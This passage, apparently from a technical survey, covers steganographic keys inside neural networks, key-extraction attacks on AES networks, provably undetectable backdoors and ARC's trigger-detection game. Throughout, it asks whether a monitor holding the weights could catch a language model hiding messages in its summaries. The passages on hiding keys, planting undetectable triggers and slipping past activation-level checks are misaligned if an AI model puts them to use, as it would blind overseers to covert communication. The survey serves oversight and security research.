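The rest of AES needs nothing more complicated. After the first XOR with the key, the cipher goes through ten rounds. Each round looks up every byte in S, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four (except in the last round) and XORs in another 16 bytes derived from the key. The mixing takes only XORs and two more byte tables, and moving a byte just means connecting different neurons. The finished network gives the correct AES output for every block of zeros and ones.

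Such a network takes little time to run compared with a language model. In the benchmarks published with the code for *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B took 1.79 seconds to process 2,048 tokens, while the AES network took about 6 milliseconds for an equivalent amount of data. If the company's model used AES to choose its wordings, the monitor probably wouldn't be able to tell from the running time.

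### Reading the key from the outputs

To find a key bit k, the attacker sets the matching input x to 0 and then moves it slightly down and slightly up. The XOR formula gives the distance between x and k:

| Input x | Result if k = 0 | Result if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If k is 0, moving x down or up gives all the later neurons the same values, so the network's final outputs are identical. If k is 1, the results are 1.1 and 0.9, and the difference usually carries through all ten rounds to the output. The attacker only has to check whether the two outputs match.

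Repeating this for all 128 inputs gives the whole key, because AES-128 starts by XORing the block with the key itself. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the key's length. Gerault and colleagues report a 100% success rate against all ten rounds, and the IACR, the cryptographers' association that runs the Eurocrypt conference, reproduced the paper's results. In a sample run of the published code, 512 pairs of inputs were enough to recover all 128 bits.

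The designer could try to stop this by clipping the inputs to the range 0 to 1. The attacker then can't move x below 0 to make the comparison, but can attack the table S instead. Suppose each corner function is narrow enough to be zero all around the other corners. When the inputs of S move slightly, an output bit that is 0 stays at 0 because all its corner functions are zero there, while an output bit that is 1 changes because one of its corner functions is nonzero. The whole output of S therefore stays unchanged only if all eight bits are 0, which happens for just one input byte, 01010010.

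The attacker therefore tries different values for one byte of the block, moving each slightly, until the final output stops reacting. If this happens at 11110000, the key byte is

11110000 ⊕ 01010010 = 10100010

Recovering the whole key takes at most 4,096 tests, the same number that differential computation analysis needs, but the attacker doesn't have to record any internal values.

Longer keys take more work to recover, because the first XOR uses only 16 bytes of the key. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, recovered the other 16 bytes of an AES-256 key with about 2³⁹ (550 billion) queries. They write that earlier attacks had recovered only the first 16 bytes. But five months earlier, Kwangjo Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, reported recovering complete keys of all three AES lengths in linear time, with no failures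 in 1,000 random keys per length. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Kwangjo Kim's attacker can send values directly into later rounds, as a monitor with the weights could.

### Why real numbers reveal more than bits

A password check most easily shows the difference between real-valued inputs and bits. A corner function is a point function, so an attacker who can send only bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ guesses to find an n-bit password.

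With real numbers, n queries are enough. The attacker sets every input to 0.5, then raises one of them by n and looks at the output. For the corner function above, the three queries give:

- (3.5, 0.5, 0.5): ReLU(3.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 2.5, so the first bit is 1.
- (0.5, 3.5, 0.5): ReLU(0.5 − 3.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, so the second bit is 0.
- (0.5, 0.5, 3.5): ReLU(0.5 − 0.5 + 3.5 − 1) = 2.5, so the third bit is 1.

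A large input turns the neuron on if that input's weight is positive and keeps it off if the weight is negative. The signs of the weights give the bits of the password, so an attacker can recover a 128-bit password with 128 queries instead of around 10³⁸.

### Filtering and masking the inputs

Gerault and colleagues also found a way to protect any cryptographic function in a ReLU network against these attacks. They leave the AES network as it is and add two components around it:

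- **A filter** turns every input below 1/3 into 0 and every input above 2/3 into 1. Between these values its output rises in a straight line, because a ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1.
- **A mask** measures how far the inputs are from being bits. An input adds 1 to the mask if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and nothing if it is at most 0 or at least 1, with straight lines in between. The network subtracts the mask from each output bit and replaces negative results with 0.

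For ordinary bits, the mask is 0 and the output is correct. If any input is between 1/3 and 2/3, the filter may pass a fraction to the AES network, but the mask is then at least 1 and the whole output is 0.

In all other cases, the AES network receives exact bits. If the attacker sets one input to 0.1 and the others to exact bits, the filter turns the 0.1 into 0, the mask is 0.3, and every 1 in the output becomes 0.7. The attacker could have calculated this from the output for the same input with 0 in place of 0.1, and so learns nothing new about the key.

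The proof uses this idea to show that real-valued queries reveal no more about the key than queries with bits do. The protection adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. In the published benchmarks, it slowed encryption by 0.3% to 2.8%.

The same method protects a network that checks signatures, such as a receiver that acts only on signed messages. This network contains no secret key, but an attacker without a valid signature might find a string of fractions, rather than bits, that it accepts. The designer can prevent this by making the network reject any input that isn't close to a string of bits.

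The proof assumes exact arithmetic, however, and computers round. In the common 32-bit format, numbers around three million are multiples of 1/4. The filter computes

3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

which should be 1 for any large x. But if x is 3,000,000, rounding turns the two terms into 2,999,999.75 and 2,999,999.25, and the filter's output is 1.5. The XOR then gives 1.5 if the key bit is 0 and 0.5 if it is 1. The mask doesn't cover this up, because it is 0 for large inputs.

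For each of four common number formats, Kim and Lee found an input that the filter fails to turn into a bit, and used it to recover the key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 queries. Higher precision doesn't prevent the attack. They blocked it by forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before it reaches the filter, but it is still unknown whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure with rounding.

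### A monitor that has the weights

Even with exact arithmetic, the proof covers only attackers who can't see the key. In the first version of the slides, the key enters the network through extra inputs that the attacker can neither see nor change. In a later version, Shamir and colleagues store the key in the weights but still assume that the attacker can't see the weights, although the company's monitor can.

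The AES network behind the filter is still the one that Gerault and colleagues broke. A monitor with the weights can remove the filter and the mask and then attack that network. It may not need to, because a stored key bit is the constant k in a neuron that computes ReLU(x − k). If the designer hasn't disguised the network further, the monitor can read the key from 128 such constants.

Automatic translation has the same limitation. Jin, Ma and Lin (2025), in *Repurposing Neural Networks for Efficient Cryptographic Computation*, built a tool that turns AES programs into neural networks to make them run faster on AI hardware. They show that the network's internal values match those of the original program at every step, so someone who watches the network run learns no more than they would from watching the program. But the network also hides the key no better than an ordinary AES program, which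 holds it in memory.

To hide the key from this monitor, the designer would need something like the masking and fake computations in the WhibOx entries, or iO. The monitor can also change values, as well as record them as in differential computation analysis. An ordinary user can send a language model only tokens, and the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, so the user can't set an input to 0.1. A monitor with the weights can overwrite any activation in any layer with any number, so it can make its small changes after any filter the designer has installed.

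For example, the monitor could run the company's model on the start of a summary and stop just before the network combines the text with the key. It could then move one activation slightly down and slightly up, and compare the resulting probabilities for "the team fixed" and "engineers repaired". If the probabilities match in both cases, the key bit may be 0. Unlike differential computation analysis, this method needs only a few runs per key bit and no statistics.

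The monitor would have difficulty knowing which activations to change. In a network with 32 layers of 4,096 activations, lowering and then raising each one separately takes about 262,000 runs for a single token, which a large developer could do. But these runs measure only how strongly each activation affects the output. To read a key bit from the results, the monitor has to know which activations represent the input bits and which values represent 0 and 1. The designer could also spread each bit over many activations, so the monitor would have to find the right combination to change.

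Most language models also use smoother functions than ReLU. Shamir and colleagues show that the attack can be adapted to one of these, the sigmoid, because moving x down still has the same effect as moving it up if the key bit is 0, and a different effect if the bit is 1. Gerault and colleagues tested networks that only computed AES, so we don't yet know how well the attack works on a cipher inside a language model.

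### Whether training could produce a strong cipher

Gerault and colleagues built their network by hand. In the talk, Shamir said that researchers' many attempts to train a network to compute AES had all failed. A trained network can memorise its training examples, but it can't encrypt a new block, because a good cipher leaves no simple patterns in them.

This failure is expected if AES behaves like a pseudorandom function, as cryptographers believe. A training method that learned to predict new AES outputs from examples could also distinguish them from random outputs, which should be infeasible without the key. Larger networks and more data therefore shouldn't help unless AES has an undiscovered weakness.

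A recent experiment is consistent with Shamir's remark but is a weak test of it. *Scalable Neural Cryptanalysis of Block Ciphers in Federated Attack Environments* (2026) trained networks on about a million pairs of inputs and outputs under a fixed key. The networks learned toy ciphers almost perfectly, along with a single round of two real ciphers, DES and SPECK. On AES-128, they predicted each output bit with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, even with only one round.

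An ordinary program could learn one round of AES from a little over a thousand examples by solving linear equations, because each output bit is the XOR of at most four unknown functions, each of a single input byte. The failure on one round is therefore stronger evidence of limits in the training method and the networks than of the strength of AES. The networks were also small. One type had at most 256 neurons in a layer, while the hand-built version needs 16,384 to look up all 16 bytes of a block in S.

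Training can succeed if it uses more than the cipher's inputs and outputs. In *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack*, Zimerman, Nachmani and Wolf (2021) trained a small ReLU network to copy the table S, and the network got every output right. The table has only 256 possible inputs, so training could cover all of them. A designer could train a network on each step of AES separately and then connect the networks, but it is easier for someone who knows the steps and the key to write the weights directly. A monitor that finds full AES in a model should therefore suspect that someone put it there on purpose.

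Training on outputs alone does work for weaker functions. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, used permuted congruential generators, which produce random-looking numbers for simulations but aren't meant for cryptography. Such a generator keeps a hidden number s and updates it by the rule

s → (a·s + c) mod m

where a, c and m are fixed. It then outputs some of the bits of s after shifting and scrambling them. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next output after seeing enough earlier ones, even for values of a and c that were not in the training data.

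The largest generators in these experiments had m = 2²², and the network had about 50 million parameters. The network needed roughly ½√m earlier outputs, or 1,024 at this size, to predict the next one with 90% accuracy. At m = 2²⁰ and above, training stalled unless Tao and Barkeshli started from a network that had already learned a smaller generator and mixed in some of the easier examples. The default generator in the software library NumPy has a 128-bit state, so a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs to predict it if the same relationship held.

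The failures with AES don't rule out a language model developing its own steganographic rule in training, because that rule wouldn't have to match an existing cipher. But if the rule were only as complex as the generators that Tao and Barkeshli's networks learned, a monitor that knew the type of rule could find the secret values by brute force. According to Tao and Barkeshli, the number of steps in such a search grows as m^2.5, which is roughly 2⁵⁵ for m = 2²². At a trillion steps a second, the search would take about ten hours.

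## Backdoors that inspection of the weights cannot detect

Anyone who reads the weights of a hand-built AES network can recover its key, but some secrets about a network are provably hard to find even with a complete copy of it. The known examples are backdoors, which are planted in a model to give special control over it to whoever holds a secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a network for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret that lets it alter a few unimportant digits of any application so that the network approves it. The firm can then sell this service to applicants.

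Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor using a version of the warden's game with whole networks instead of texts. An inspector gets a network from either a normal training procedure or one that plants a backdoor, and has to work out which. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector has at most a negligible advantage over guessing.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if inspectors cannot detect it by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if they cannot detect it even when they have every weight.

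### A signature check in any network

One of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions can add a backdoor to any network. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret signing key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The firm adds a component that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the network's decision; otherwise it does nothing.

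An inspector could see a difference from the original network only by forging a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. Reading the weights doesn't help with the forgery, because they contain only the public key. Even someone who has seen many altered applications can't produce a new one. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but its weights no longer change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

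But this backdoor is only black-box undetectable. Someone who reads the weights may well find the signature check, and there is no reason for an ordinary loan model to contain one.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability only for much simpler networks. One type has a single hidden layer of cosines and computes

decision(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

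In this method, called random Fourier features, the trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and fits only the output weights wᵢ to the training data.

The dishonest firm runs the same method on the same data and changes only the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution that looks like a bell curve (a Gaussian) but has a hidden regularity in one secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the whole sum, so a rejection becomes an approval. Detecting the regularity is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, the regular grids of points on which much post-quantum cryptography depends. A similar theorem covers a single layer of random ReLU neurons. It holds if nobody can efficiently detect a planted clique, a group of points that someone has secretly linked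 to one another in a large random network.

In practice, developers usually go on to train the first layer as well, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove that the white-box backdoors would survive this. The secret for the cosine network also leaks easily, because an altered application is the original plus the secret, and anyone who sees both can subtract one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an efficient attacker without the secret can produce stronger alterations than the firm can with it, so the backdoor gives the firm no real advantage even though it is undetectable.

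### Networks that everyone obfuscates

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks of any design, but they had to assume that an honest developer normally converts a trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit with iO and converts it back into a network before releasing it. They argue that developers would have good reasons to do this, since obfuscation could protect trade secrets and private training data.

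A dishonest developer adds a second, malicious circuit before the obfuscation step. The network switches to this circuit only if the input contains a secret string s and a valid signature. The weights contain t = PRG(s) instead of s, where PRG is a length-doubling pseudorandom generator. The network applies PRG to the string in the input and compares the result with t.

As in Sahai and Waters's proof, no efficient inspector can tell if a truly random string replaces t. After that replacement, almost certainly no input can activate the malicious circuit, so the network behaves exactly like the honest one, and iO hides the remaining difference between them. The theorem assumes only that iO and one-way functions exist.

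For language models, the secret string must be hidden in the prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable steganographic method exists. As an illustration, they suggest deliberate typos, where a correct spelling encodes 0 and a common misspelling encodes 1. This version leaves out the signature, so someone who recovers s from one prompt can use it in others. A second model that corrects typos in every prompt would block this trigger, though they expect that modified attacks could get around such defences. The larger obstacle to the attack is the amount of computation iO requires.

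### Deep networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues don't need obfuscation, and their backdoor is hard to detect even for an inspector with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix A with only m rows, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A come from a Gaussian distribution, and training never changes them.
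- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they can't map two distant points to nearly the same output or two nearby points to very different ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret list z of n values, each +1 or −1, and draws A so that every entry of Az is extremely close to zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the trainer can add z to any input x and barely change the network's output. If certain lattice problems are hard, a user without z can't efficiently find even one pair of different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

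An inspector with unlimited time could find z by trying all 2ⁿ lists, but would find similar lists in honest networks too. If a given list has probability q of bringing one row close enough to zero, an honest matrix has on average 2ⁿ × qᵐ lists that work for every row. This average reaches one when q = 2^(−n/m). For slightly larger q, such lists almost always exist, and the dishonest trainer differs from an honest one in that it knows such a list.

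Planting z still leaves a faint trace. The squares of all the entries of an honest matrix add up to mn on average. In a planted matrix, each row has almost no length in the direction of z, so the average is about mn − m. The standard deviation is about √(2mn), which makes the gap only √(m/2n) standard deviations. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no other test does much better, however long it runs:

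inspector's advantage ≤ about √(m/n)

strength of the secret ≥ about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion)

Strength is the smallest difference in output that an efficient attacker can achieve without z, divided by the largest difference that adding z can cause. A strength of 1 or less gives the trainer no advantage. Distortion measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The table uses its lowest possible value, 1.

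| n | m | √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | 2^(n/m) / √(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 8.4 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 1,024 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3.4 × 10²⁹⁶ |

With 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, an inspector equally likely to get either kind of network would identify it correctly about 55% of the time, and the secret would be extremely powerful. With 1,000 rows, the formula no longer guarantees that the secret is useful.

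These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors. Restoring the logarithm would roughly double the 0.1 in the third row. Distortion can matter much more, because these networks use the leaky ReLU function, which at its usual setting multiplies negative numbers by 0.01. Each layer can therefore reduce the figure by a factor of 100, and ten such layers would reduce 10²⁷ to about 10⁷. The theorem also allows the weights as many digits as the calculation needs. Cancelling a sum to one part in 2¹⁰⁰ takes around 100 binary digits, but the common 32-bit format keeps only 24.

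An advantage of 0.1 isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and it grows if the inspector has many networks to test. Summing the squares across a thousand planted networks of this size would widen the gap to about 2.2 standard deviations.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of clothing. Their network, whose frozen first layer had m = 256 and n = 784, turned each image into a list of numbers, with similar images placed close together. A simple classifier using these lists identified the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they made the images greyer to leave room for adding a scaled-up z. The lists for an ankle boot and its altered version could be orders of magnitude closer together than those for two ordinary pictures of boots.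 This shows that the backdoor works in a useful network, but at these sizes the formulas don't guarantee that it is strong or hard to detect. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact detectability for future work.

In separate trials on a single layer, with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, they estimated a strength of about 10⁹. For m = 10, the formula gives only about 32. The estimate is higher because they made Az far smaller than the theorem allows. Honestly generated matrices of that size almost certainly have no such z, so an inspector with unlimited time could detect the planting. A standard test of whether the entries came from a Gaussian distribution did not detect it, and whether any efficient test would is an open question.

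### What counts as an honest network

A backdoor is undetectable only in comparison with networks made in some normal way. If only dishonest developers obfuscate their networks, an inspector can reject every obfuscated network. Goldwasser and colleagues had already pointed out that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) by itself isn't enough for white-box undetectability.

The choice of comparison also matters for networks that people download today. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Nobody knows the distribution of honest weights for such networks, so the researchers created a reference by adding random noise to the original weights. They prove that the planted network is hard to tell from this reference, under an assumption related to planted cliques.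 They argue that a fair detector shouldn't reject the reference because, under a mild condition, the noise doesn't change any of the classifier's answers.

But people who publish models don't normally add noise to them, so an inspector who has the original file, or who knows what trained weights usually look like, might notice the noise. The proof doesn't rule this out. Three existing detectors did poorly, with a mean advantage of 0.12. But on one set of test images, the planted networks were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and a buyer who knew the original accuracy could notice the drop.

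A client can also prevent some backdoors that it cannot detect. In the one-hidden-layer networks and in those of Bogdanov and colleagues, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. A client can prevent this by supplying the numbers and verifying that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that proving this to the client takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The client must also be able to specify the whole training procedure, which is difficult for someone who hired the trainer for its expertise. A company that trains its own language model is in a better position because it can generate and record the random numbers itself.

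### Secrets outside the network and keys inside it

The networks in these theorems never compute with the secrets. The bank's network can check signatures but can't sign anything, and the obfuscated network contains PRG(s) but not s. Bogdanov and colleagues' trainer uses z only to draw the matrix A, then trains the later layers from A in the ordinary way. Their proof depends on the later layers not using z. If they did, the training procedure would need z as well as A, and the weights could reveal far more than A does.

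A model that hides messages with a secret key must store the key, or some disguised form of it, in its weights, because it needs the key to choose its wording.

This helps the company's monitor. When the monitor runs the model on an ordinary week's engineering notes, the mechanism it is looking for is active, so the monitor can record or change the values the mechanism computes. An inspector who runs the bank's network on ordinary applications sees only failed signature checks and cannot make one succeed.

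A monitor may also be able to detect the backdoor from the model's behaviour. To be undetectable, a backdoored network must behave like an honest one on every input an efficient inspector can find. But under the two-draw rule, a sender favours about half of the possible wordings, and the counter determines which half. The monitor could keep the text and the payload the same, change only the counter, and see whether the model switches from favouring "the team fixed" to favouring "engineers repaired". An ordinary model's word choices also vary with context, so a single switch would be weak evidence. Frequent switches would be much stronger evidence, because changing the counter should make no difference to an honest model.

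If the model learned its rule from labelled examples, the monitor has a further advantage. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a training procedure that installs a backdoor rule only through the labels on the training data is also an efficient method for learning that rule. A defender who has the weights, knows the procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and get a working copy of the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, nobody can install it this way.

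Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together with the number of examples when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key came from a cryptographically hard problem.

The same reasoning applies to a steganographic rule if its training labels were the bits assigned to different wordings. A defender may struggle to find examples of an ordinary backdoor's trigger, but a monitor can generate labelled examples of a sender's rule by running the model on as many wordings as it likes. The copy would reproduce the rule, though it wouldn't necessarily reveal the key string. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover keys that someone writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers used in training. It also doesn't apply to a code that two copies of a model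 develop together, because no labels specify that code in advance.

### When the key is absent or inactive

The monitor loses part of its advantage if the decoding key is stored outside the model. If a sender uses public-key steganography, its weights contain only the public key, as the bank's network does. Unlike the signature check, though, the sender's encryption step runs every time it hides a message.

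A receiver, too, can sometimes work without a secret in its weights. If it only has to recognise one fixed command, such as an order to approve the next invoice, it can store PRG(s) for comparison, as in Kalavasis and colleagues' language model. A monitor may find the comparison and understand it fully, but still be unable to work out which text would trigger the approval. This works only for commands the designer chose in advance, not for arbitrary sentences.

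In theory, a model could contain a steganographic key that an efficient monitor can neither detect nor extract while the key is inactive. Kalavasis and colleagues allow the malicious circuit to be any model, so it could be a sender with its own key K. If an efficient monitor could extract K from the released weights, whoever chose K could use that monitor to tell backdoored models from honest ones by checking whether it returned K, since an honest model contains no trace of K. Their theorem rules out any efficient way to tell the two apart, so no efficient monitor can extract K before the trigger arrives.

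This result would apply to language models only if honest developers obfuscated theirs as well. It also protects the key only while the monitor lacks the trigger. If the company logs every prompt, the monitor can rerun the one that activated the sender, and may then be able to use the sender as a decoder.

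## Detecting a trigger at run time, and what the training record adds

A monitor that can't find a dormant trigger in the weights can still check each prompt as it arrives. If a prompt contains the trigger, the monitor only has to recognise it, not search for it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) modelled this task as a game and worked out when the monitor can win.

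### The rules of the game

An attacker and a defender play with a class of functions, such as all neural networks of a certain design. Each function takes an input of n bits and returns one bit. For a language model, the bit could be whether its summary says "the team fixed". A round has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f from the class.
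2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each half the time, and must say which.

The defender has the full description of the function and can draw more ordinary inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

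If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original, leaving the defender no way to detect the backdoor. The attacker must also commit to f before seeing the trigger, x\*. Suppose the class consists of password checks that each accept a single input. An attacker who already knew x\* could make f the check that accepts x\*, and f\* a check that accepts some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would then see a random password check and an unrelated input.

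The game fits a sender or receiver that stays inactive on almost every prompt, like the malicious circuit of Kalavasis and colleagues. It doesn't cover a model that hides something in every weekly summary, because such a model differs from an honest one on too many inputs. A monitor that wins the game learns that a particular prompt changes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't learn the key.

### Relearning the function

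If the defender has unlimited time, its chances depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. For example, the functions that answer 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 for the rest have a VC dimension of 1, because some threshold gives either answer for any single number, but none gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

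Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is, up to a constant factor in the last term,

max(1/2, 1 − VC dimension × ε)

The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/VC, and only then.

To check a suspect input for a trigger, the defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received, f\*, and learns a new function from these examples. There is at most a one in five chance that the examples include an input on which f and f\* differ. Usually, then, the labels all match f's, and the new function predicts f's answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from f\*'s answer on the suspect input, the defender reports a trigger.

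With enough repetitions, the proof limits the defender's chance of losing to about 15 × VC × ε. For a network with a VC dimension of seven billion and a backdoor that affects one ordinary input in a trillion, the limit is about 10%. Each new function would need 200 billion labelled examples, and the proof requires on the order of a thousand repetitions.

No method can do much better when ε reaches 1/VC. The attacker can pick a set of inputs, equal in number to the VC dimension, on which the class allows every combination of answers. It makes these inputs equally likely, chooses f's answers on them at random and flips the answer on the trigger. Because every combination was possible, no method can tell that the flipped answer is wrong.

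The learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time, but if the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead. Every efficiently learnable class therefore has an efficient defence, provided ε is small enough. "Efficiently learnable" here means that a polynomial-time algorithm can reach any desired accuracy from random examples, for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs.

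ARC doubts this defence would work against a trigger that a model developed in ordinary training, because the same kind of training might produce the same behaviour in the new model. The trigger also wouldn't be random, since it would depend on what the model had learned to detect.

### Checking the mechanism in a decision tree

A defender can also look at how a function reaches its answer. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the tree is moderately sized and the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to follow the suspect input down the tree and report a trigger if the leaf is unusually deep.

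Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and f and f\* may differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. An input reaches a leaf at depth k if it matches k particular bits, as a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs do. Every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees also gets different answers from them, so the depths of those two leaves must add up to at least 60. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more in f less than once in a million times. The trigger's leaf in f is therefore almost always shallower than 30, which makes its leaf in f\* deeper than 30. A defender that flags every input reaching a leaf at depth 30 or more makes less than one mistake in a million, whichever tree it has.

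This takes one run of the tree and no learning. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic and would like more examples. A defender might try to extend it to formulas made of logic gates by checking whether any gate receives a combination of inputs that would be rare for random data, but Thomas Read, whom the paper credits, found a way around this check. In his example, the original formula accepts an input if its last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also accepts the input whose bits are all 1 except the last. In a straightforward version of the backdoored formula, one part outputs 1 only if the first n − 1 bits are all 1, which would stand out. Read rewrote the formula so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time on random data, so no single gate receives anything unusual on the trigger. A monitor that looks for unusual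 activations one at a time could miss a trigger for the same reason.

ARC has since worked on a related problem, estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in random tests. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton argues that methods using the model's internals are more promising than black-box methods. The experiments used transformers with one to four layers.

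### A trigger that no efficient defender can recognise

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guessing at detecting the trigger in circuits of polynomial size. Christiano and colleagues prove this with the puncturable pseudorandom functions that Sahai and Waters used. The original f is an obfuscated program that computes a one-bit pseudorandom function with key K. For f\*, the attacker punctures the key at the trigger, stores the opposite of the correct bit for that one input, and obfuscates the result.

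The two programs differ on only one of 2ⁿ inputs. The defender has that input and can see the program's answer, but cannot tell from the punctured key whether the answer should have been 0 or 1. iO also hides that the attacker punctured the key.

Someone with the original key K could easily check whether an input is the trigger by computing the function on it with K and comparing the result with the program's answer. If the two differ, the input is the trigger.

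The proof requires an original function whose answers already look random, so that a flipped answer doesn't look out of place. Many triggers would be easier to notice. For example, if a model normally approves invoices for good reasons, an unjustified approval would stand out however well someone had obfuscated the weights. A choice between "the team fixed" and "engineers repaired" wouldn't stand out, so a steganographic sender is closer to the theorem's hard case than most backdoors are.

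Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn this class of circuits, so an efficient defence would have to use something other than learning.

### Why training might be different

Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense. They point out that the overseer of a training run also has the training data and can watch the whole process. This may be enough to detect a trigger despite the obfuscation, much as having the original key would be enough in their game.

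The comparison with the key has a weakness. Their attacker writes down K before obfuscating anything, so a full record of the attacker's work would contain it. But a key learned by gradient descent may never appear in readable form, because training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time.

Paul Christiano has made a more general argument that doesn't depend on such a moment. A circuit's de-obfuscation is extra information, such as a key, that lets an ordinary program work out what the circuit is doing. Christiano holds that this information is no harder to find than the obfuscated circuit itself, so if gradient descent can produce the circuit, it should also be able to find the de-obfuscation.

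Suppose an exhaustive search tries all programs in order of length until it finds one that hides messages well. It will reach a plain program with a readable key long before an obfuscated version of the same program, which is far longer. More generally, if an explanation takes no more bits than the model, an exhaustive search for the explanation takes no longer than one for the model.

Gradient descent doesn't search this way, so ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a search that improves the model in small steps, while a second search updates an explanation of the model after each step. The second search can keep up if each change to the explanation is no harder to find than the change to the model that made it necessary. It also needs a precise definition of an explanation, so that a program can score candidate explanations.

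A candidate steganographic key should be easier to score than most explanations of a model's reasoning. A monitor can test the key by decoding a few hundred blocks of text, but there is no agreed test for whether an explanation is right.

ARC gives a counterexample to the assumption about length from the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The rules fit into about 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in the grid might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answers that such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance, in which case a search that uses as much computation as the simulation would also find it. This replaces the limit on the explanation's length with a limit on the computation needed to find it. ARC considers the new limit plausible but has not proven it.

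Primality testing is a harder case for the argument. Fermat's test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a number a and seeing whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Every prime passes if a isn't a multiple of n. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a that shares no factor with it. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test for centuries before they found fast tests, in the 1970s, that reliably reject such numbers. Gradient descent might produce something like Fermat's test without producing any way to tell primes from numbers like 561, and then the record of that training run wouldn't contain one either.

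This is less of a problem for embedded keys than for explanations in general. A model that uses a key to choose its words must contain something that works as the key, whereas a model that uses Fermat's test doesn't need to contain a better primality test.

### Weights that someone constructed

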